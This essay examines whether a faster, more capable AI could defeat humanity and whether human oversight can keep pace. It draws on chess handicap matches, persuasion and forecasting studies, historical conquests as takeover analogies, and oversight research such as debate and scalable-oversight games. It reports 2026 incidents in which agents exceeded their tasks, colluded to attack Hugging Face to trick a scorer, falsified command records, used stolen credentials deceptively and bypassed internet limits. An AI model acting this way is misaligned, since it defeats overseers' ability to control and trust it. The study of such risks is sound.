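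More thinking time, however, did not always help Leela itself, and it can evidently make an agent play worse when the agent assumes the wrong kind of opponent. Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs, explained in the discussion of Benjamin's match that a deeper search tends to make Leela rate every move as losing. It then picks the move that would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent, instead of the one most likely to confuse a person. For queen odds, the team therefore limited it to 800 positions per move. Another forum member replied that the search method must be wrong, since a good one would estimate how likely the opponent is to make each reply. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had found a better method yet.

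Larger handicaps helped the humans. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. He drew an even faster match when it played without its queen.

The hardest recent test was a public challenge in March 2026. Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest permitted speed, and only Xiong came out ahead. He had a losing record on his first day, and said his earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped. Leela did over 100 points better at the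 faster speeds, although players had usually practised at those first.

titotal's broader point therefore survives, since a large enough handicap defeats any player. But the handicap that let an amateur beat Stockfish would not be enough against a program that understands human mistakes. By late 2025 the Leela team thought that someone needed to be nearly an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games when Leela had no queen.

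People also need skill to use an advantage. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. In the slow rook games, everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% for accuracy on the website's own scale, and some people who scored 90% to 92% lost. If people use their advantages over an AI only as well as the eight-year-old uses the knight, those advantages may be worth very little.

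Chess leaves out much that might favour the more intelligent side in the real world. Players take turns, so a fast one can't make several moves while a slow one is thinking. They also can't hide pieces, turn the opponent's pieces against them, or postpone the game until their position is better. A commenter on titotal's essay argued that a clever agent with few resources would use tactics like these rather than start an open war it expected to lose. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, but adds that humanity's lead in resources could be far larger than an extra queen in chess. An AI that people discovered early would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and its intelligence would not stop a missile on its way to its data centre.

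### Humanity as an opponent

Any of Leela's opponents could probably have beaten it easily by copying Stockfish's moves, which is why the organisers refused the prize to anyone they suspected of doing so. In a conflict with an AI, people would be free to use such tools. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, questions whether AI systems acting on their own would be radically more powerful than humans who also have AI tools. If people's tools are nearly as good as the AI they oppose, the AI's advantage is only its small lead over those tools, plus whatever people lose by being slow to act on advice.

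In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to equating intelligence with the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he points out, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People achieve most of their goals with the help of a worldwide economy, in which thinking is only one component. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon have to wait for more chips and electricity. He also quotes Ramez Naam, who argues that organisations such as Intel are already superhuman intelligences, whose engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. Such organisations have grown steadily rather than explosively, and none has taken over the world economy on which it depends.

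This is a good reason to doubt that a clever program would be powerful as soon as someone switched it on. It is less convincing once people have connected the program to the economy. Like Intel, an agent with a bank account can rent computers and hire engineers, and it does not need to own a factory. It would need to win particular contests over who controls existing tools, rather than achieve goals vastly better than humanity as a whole. Vinding finds such a takeover extremely hard to imagine, because so many people have to cooperate to run those tools.

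An AI's developer can also run as many copies of it as the hardware allows, and if the copies have the same aims, they may avoid much of the bargaining that slows down governments and companies. But they may still coordinate poorly, as in the Bun port, where copies of one model destroyed each other's work within minutes. Copies also share weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a flaw like the blind spot in Go programs could use it against every copy until someone repairs it.

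The same problem could affect humanity's tools. Suppose a government asks five AI systems to look for threats, and each misses one threat in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same threat only once in 100,000 cases. If similar training gave them the same blind spot, all five could miss the same one threat in ten. They might also have picked up the same aims as the agent they are meant to guard against. People's tools are therefore a much better defence if their failures and aims differ from the agent's.

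### Cortés and Pizarro

Small, experienced groups have sometimes defeated very large societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 600 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa, the Inca emperor, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Pizarro had spent about thirty years in the Americas, and he seized the emperor much as Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. Atahualpa had never dealt with Spaniards and accepted their invitation to meet.

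In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, used these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. The obvious objection is that disease and local allies contributed much to the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. By then the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the capital, killing hundreds of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor and set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won.

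Kokotajlo replied that disease cannot be the whole explanation, because the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, where disease did not favor Europeans. But Albuquerque had ships with powerful guns, and Cortés and Pizarro had horses and steel, so none of the three is good evidence for what better reasoning achieves by itself. People also remember successful expeditions more than failures such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528. Only four of them reached Mexico.

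Cortés's alliances matter more to premise 5 than his guns do. He overcame his lack of numbers by recruiting his enemy's enemies, and an AI with no army could try to do the same. Humanity's size protects it much less if some people would fight for the AI. Cortés's allies had reasons for helping him that did not depend on his being cleverer than they were, but he still had to win them over.

### Winning people over

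*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared several AI models with skilled human persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

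| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching only partly closed the gap between them and the AI.

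The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI therefore seems to have won by producing more material rather than by reasoning better about each point. That supports premise 1, about speed, more than premise 5. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

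In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had disappeared after about four and a half months.

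An AI trying to recruit allies would face a harder task. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about a policy, or about how to spend at most a pound, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. If an AI asked a general to disobey orders, the general would have far more to lose and could consult colleagues first. The AI would also have to work out which people it needed and keep them on its side for months. But it could talk to millions of people at once and return to each every week. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

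### Predicting events

Strategists also need to judge what is likely to happen. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI models, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. One question in the contest was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that there were hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs finished second and fifth, with humans third and fourth.

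Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published while the contest was still running, warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the AI forecasters, so the caution goes against his interest. He also thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment and AI's main advantage is speed. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, which is 80 times faster if he means a 40-hour week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

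Winning the Cup is an achievement, since forecasters must deal with incomplete information and events nobody has practised. But the questions concerned only the next few months, whereas Tetlock's experts did badly at predicting politics over much longer periods. A forecaster also doesn't have to change anything or face an opponent who reacts to the forecast.

A strategist needs to predict what each possible choice would lead to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters at such questions.

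Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose countries that enlarge their armies go to war more often, mainly because they enlarge them when they expect an attack. A forecaster who hears that a country is recruiting soldiers would be right to raise the probability of war, but a ruler who dismissed the soldiers to make war less likely could invite the attack.

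## Human oversight of a faster and more experienced agent

People could still control an agent that reasons better than any ruler if they could see what it was doing and stop it in time. Premise 6 is that they could not do this reliably. Overseers can fail because harm happens before anyone reacts, because the agent produces more than they can read, or because they cannot judge what they have read.

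An agent's speed gives its human overseer more work to check and less time to check it before it takes effect, while its superior skill makes the work hard to understand. Suppose a lawyer supervises an agent that drafts contracts as well as she does but 100 times as fast. She could understand any contract it wrote, but each evening she would have 100 days' worth of drafting to check, and the agent might already have sent some of it to clients. Slowing the agent to her own pace would solve both problems.

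Now suppose the agent is a far better lawyer than she is but writes only one clause a day. She has all day to study the clause and can easily stop the agent from sending it. She may still not see that it will cost her client a fortune in ten years.

### When OpenAI found out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice took a week or more to learn what its agents had done. On 18 June an agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. From 11 to 13 July, other agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

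These dates show that people can be slow to notice what an agent has done, but they don't show that the agents thought quickly. A human burglar can also go undetected for a week. The time people need to respond has three parts:

response time = time to notice + time to understand + time to act

The agent's speed determines how much it can do in that time.

People can have an effective remedy and still fail to use it in time. Wiener illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Wiener wrote that the boy might have drowned before he found the right spell, even if it was somewhere in his master's library.

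Automatic alarms can help people notice a problem sooner. A bank's computers can block a stolen card within seconds, because the bank has seen many thefts and knows what suspicious payments look like. An alarm is less likely to catch something nobody has seen before. Delay matters most when people cannot undo the harm. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't make medical records private again once someone has copied them.

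### More than anyone can read

The attack on Hugging Face also left investigators with too much to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while it tested their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks.

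METR, whose three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

Overseers can read a random sample instead. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of some of its own commands. As far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small tests of the technique. A random sample of 40 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one with a falsified record. If only one transcript in 10,000 had contained one, the chance would have been 0.4%. Sampling can therefore show what agents often do, but it will probably miss a rare act. At the length assumed above, one person would need two working years to read 40 transcripts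 in full.

Volume is already a problem in ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

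The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company handled the difference mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
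| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and even fell slightly. It should have risen if the thinner review had let through many more faulty changes. Developers also did not seem to make an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This counts against the assumption that less human reading must lead to worse results. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may never have caught much.

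He and his colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that reversals don't reveal faults nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. The company could also undo a bad change fairly easily, but not everything an agent might do is so easy to undo.

Reviewers used to be able to take a long, polished scientific paper as a sign of months of careful work. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that AI has made such prose available to anyone, so its quality no longer separates good research from bad. One author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a round of reviewing. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing, and expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers.

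### A child who must hire an adult

Even an overseer with plenty of time may be unable to judge what an agent proposes. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, by Cotra, illustrates this with an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to ask. The child must hire an adult to run the company without seeing CVs or references, relying on interviews and work trials that the child designs.

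The child could ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but would not know which strategies were sound. Choosing the candidate whose decisions were most like the child's own would probably ruin the company. The child could also let several candidates run the company for a while and keep the one who seemed to do best. But that candidate might be neglecting the long term to please the child, or behaving well only until the trial was over.

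Cotra calls the candidates who sincerely want to help Saints, those who want only the child's approval Sycophants, and those with plans of their own Schemers. Even a Sycophant might harm the child by faithfully carrying out a terrible strategy that sounded good at the interview. An overseer can therefore fail to understand an agent's plans whatever the agent wants, although the failure is more dangerous if the agent's aims are bad.

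Adults, however, often supervise people who know much more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but can ask a second surgeon before agreeing to an operation and notice afterwards whether the pain has gone. A judge who knows no chemistry can listen to chemists from both sides challenge each other's evidence. Company directors who couldn't prepare the accounts can hire auditors, and they can dismiss the chief executive without understanding every decision.

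The patient, the judge and the directors can get help from other experts, but Cotra's child cannot. People overseeing a superhuman AI would have some advantages over the child, such as records of how well the system had done on earlier tasks. But no human could do the second surgeon's job, so another AI would have to do it, and it might make the same mistakes as the first AI. Results that took decades to appear would also be little help. Even among humans, these arrangements sometimes fail, as when auditors approve fraudulent accounts.

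### When checking is easier than producing

Oversight would be much easier if checking work took less skill than producing it. Some defenders of human oversight expect this to be true in general, and it is true of many puzzles. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check in a minute that 83 × 97 works.

A formal proof is one of the clearest cases. Every step in a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the program that checks it needs no mathematical insight. This is why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could pass its checks before any human fully understood it. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. A computer can accept a proof that does not match the paper published with it, as happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

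Long-term plans are hard to review. Suppose an agent proposes a thirty-year policy on military alliances. A reviewer would have to predict how other governments would respond, think of alternatives the agent had not mentioned, and check every stage for possible failures. This takes much of the skill needed to write the plan. The reviewer could wait thirty years to see what happened, but by then it would be too late to reject the plan, and a good result might have been luck.

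Even so, a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer might never notice that the policy depends on a port that freezes in winter, but could quickly look this up once a critic mentioned it. If a capable AI can act as critic, a less capable overseer may only need to check the objections it raises.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed an oversight method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Supporters hope the honest side can expose any falsehood the other side tells.

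In early tests, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. Some of the benefit had probably come from debaters passing on evidence, which doesn't show that they helped the judge reason better.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 judges who were not experts in the subjects. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

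Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a comparison experiment, a single copy argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore helped people when a lone adviser did not, but it left them only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

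AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of similar AI judges discuss their answers. A minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. This pattern reversed in groups of more varied judges.

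Elasky and colleagues used a simpler form of debate for programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the proposer defended without a critic. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

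| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each could solve alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | no clear effect |
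| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | no clear effect |

When the critic helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong answers. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs with no clear effect, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critique. Letting the models reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so a single critique seems to be enough.

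This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. If it is right, a wider capability gap can help the critic find flaws that the judge would miss, but may leave the judge less able to check them. The judge can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by running the program, but may have no comparable test for a claim that a thirty-year plan misjudges a foreign government.

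Other researchers have asked whether an AI can become better than its teacher. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and see whether it surpasses the weaker one. Collin Burns and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2023, and Elasky and colleagues cite them as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. One way to measure success is

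share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

A strong model can learn from a weaker teacher because it may already know a good deal about the task, so the teacher's answers only need to show it what to do. It may ignore the teacher's scattered mistakes, but it can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as always preferring the longer answer. People's mistakes about work they don't understand may well follow patterns. Experiments with two AI models can't settle how a superhuman system would learn from human teachers.

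In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to see through or contain a "Houdini", and rated each model in each role using the chess rating formula. The table gives their estimates for a Houdini 400 rating points above the Guard in general ability, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of 91%.

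| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade the judge that its side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid exposure until enough of the five villagers are out of the game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who chose at random would be right 50% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated all four figures from lines fitted to the games. The figures already allow for several steps of oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For example, if one large step would succeed 60% of the time and each of three smaller steps 90%, the chain of three would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time, because every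 step has to succeed. More steps can therefore help, but the estimated success rates still fell as the overseen system became stronger.

The games also gave some reasons for optimism. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the Guards more than the Houdinis. Backdoor Code favoured the Houdinis, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked; they were no better at concealing the working faults. The researchers had to instruct the models to play these parts, and a model acting out an escape may behave very differently from one that is trying to escape.

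Even a small chance of failure matters if people have to succeed again and again. If each round of oversight has a probability p of failing, and any failure is permanent, then

rounds until the chance of still having control is one half = log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

At a 1% risk each month, that takes 69 months, a little under six years.

### Reading a model's reasoning

People understand a system's decision more easily when they can see how the system reached it. Wiener warned that when a machine learns, its designer and operator lose their understanding of many of the steps that lead to its conclusions. People have regained some of that understanding with models that write out their reasoning before they act.

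METR's investigators relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. They seem to have joined it mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would judge their work, in the hope of tricking it. An investigator who saw only their commands might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. Many agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions but did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning.

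Overseers may not always have this help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Reasoning can be hard to follow even when a model isn't hiding anything, and the shorthand Astra invented in the ARC-AGI-3 games may be an example. But if people can't follow the reasoning of later models, they will have to judge those models more by what they do, and may discover a bad plan only when a model carries it out.

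### AI assistants for overseers

Overseers can use AI to read what they cannot read themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the assistant alone or people working without it.

An assistant can read thousands of messages an hour and raise an alarm at any time of day, so it is well suited to reducing delays and the amount people have to read. But when people can't judge a plan themselves, they may not be able to judge the assistant's opinion of it either, so the assistant has to be trustworthy as well as fast.

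The investigation at OpenAI shows how difficult human oversight can be. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse the records. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this output. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

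The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of an assistant lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

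One way to test an assistant is to plant 100 known faults and count how many it finds. This measures how well it finds faults that people can think of, but a superhuman agent might make faults of other kinds. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so an assistant with bad aims might report every fault it finds during the test and fewer afterwards.

Using several assistants helps less if they all think alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, as judged by 45 experts. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A second AI reviewer may therefore add less new information than a second human.

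A conference trial described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) also suggests that AI reviewers work better alongside people than as replacements for them. In a survey of authors and reviewers, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% said the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

Cotra reports that optimists and pessimists disagree about whether AI systems could keep each other in check. Optimists would reward a model for reporting another model's misconduct, so even a Sycophant would have a reason to expose a Schemer. Pessimists expect most powerful models to be Schemers, which would gain more by cooperating with each other once they were stronger than people. The agents in the July case cooperated on a large scale against their instructions, but this does not show that an AI assigned to watch them would have joined in.

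### Making the machine wait

Slowing the machine down can also meet Wiener's condition that understanding keep pace with it. The simplest method is an approval point, where an agent has to stop until a person agrees to its next step. Suppose a task would take a person eight hours, and an agent with a speedup factor of 100 can do it in about five minutes. If the agent has to wait an hour for approval, the task takes about 65 minutes. The agent is still more than seven times as fast as the person, but it has lost most of its speed advantage.

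If 100 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day, and each request takes three minutes to check, people would spend 100 hours a day checking them. They may start to approve requests without reading them properly, as some reviewers in the code study may have done. A company can reduce the load by requiring approval only for actions that people can't easily undo, such as sending money or deleting records. But an agent might still cause harm through many small actions that each look harmless.

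AI companies can also pause their own work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

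OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. These pauses show that companies can stop when they see a reason to. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, so they could only prevent further harm.

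On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first of these steps. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Outside evaluators could help companies confirm that their rivals were keeping to an agreed pace, though they would not slow development by themselves.

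Such confirmation matters because a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so. If two companies are equally advanced and one stops for six months, it may come back six months behind. It could lose customers and the income that pays for its safety research, and the most capable system might then belong to a company that takes less care. An agreement spreads the losses among its members, but each can gain by secretly breaking it, and companies and countries outside it can carry on.

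Some powerful people reject a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need one and cited the company's delay of one of its own models for safety and security reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This example supports leaving the decision to each company, but a company can only respond to dangers it has noticed. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI, including new medical treatments.

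The benefit of waiting depends on what people could learn in the meantime. Cotra reports that optimists expect many chances to practise on weaker systems and adapt the solutions for stronger ones, while pessimists expect few chances to practise on the hardest problems, such as deliberate deception. In either case, extra months would let overseers catch up on their reading, but would help with a thirty-year plan only if someone used the time to find a better way of checking it.
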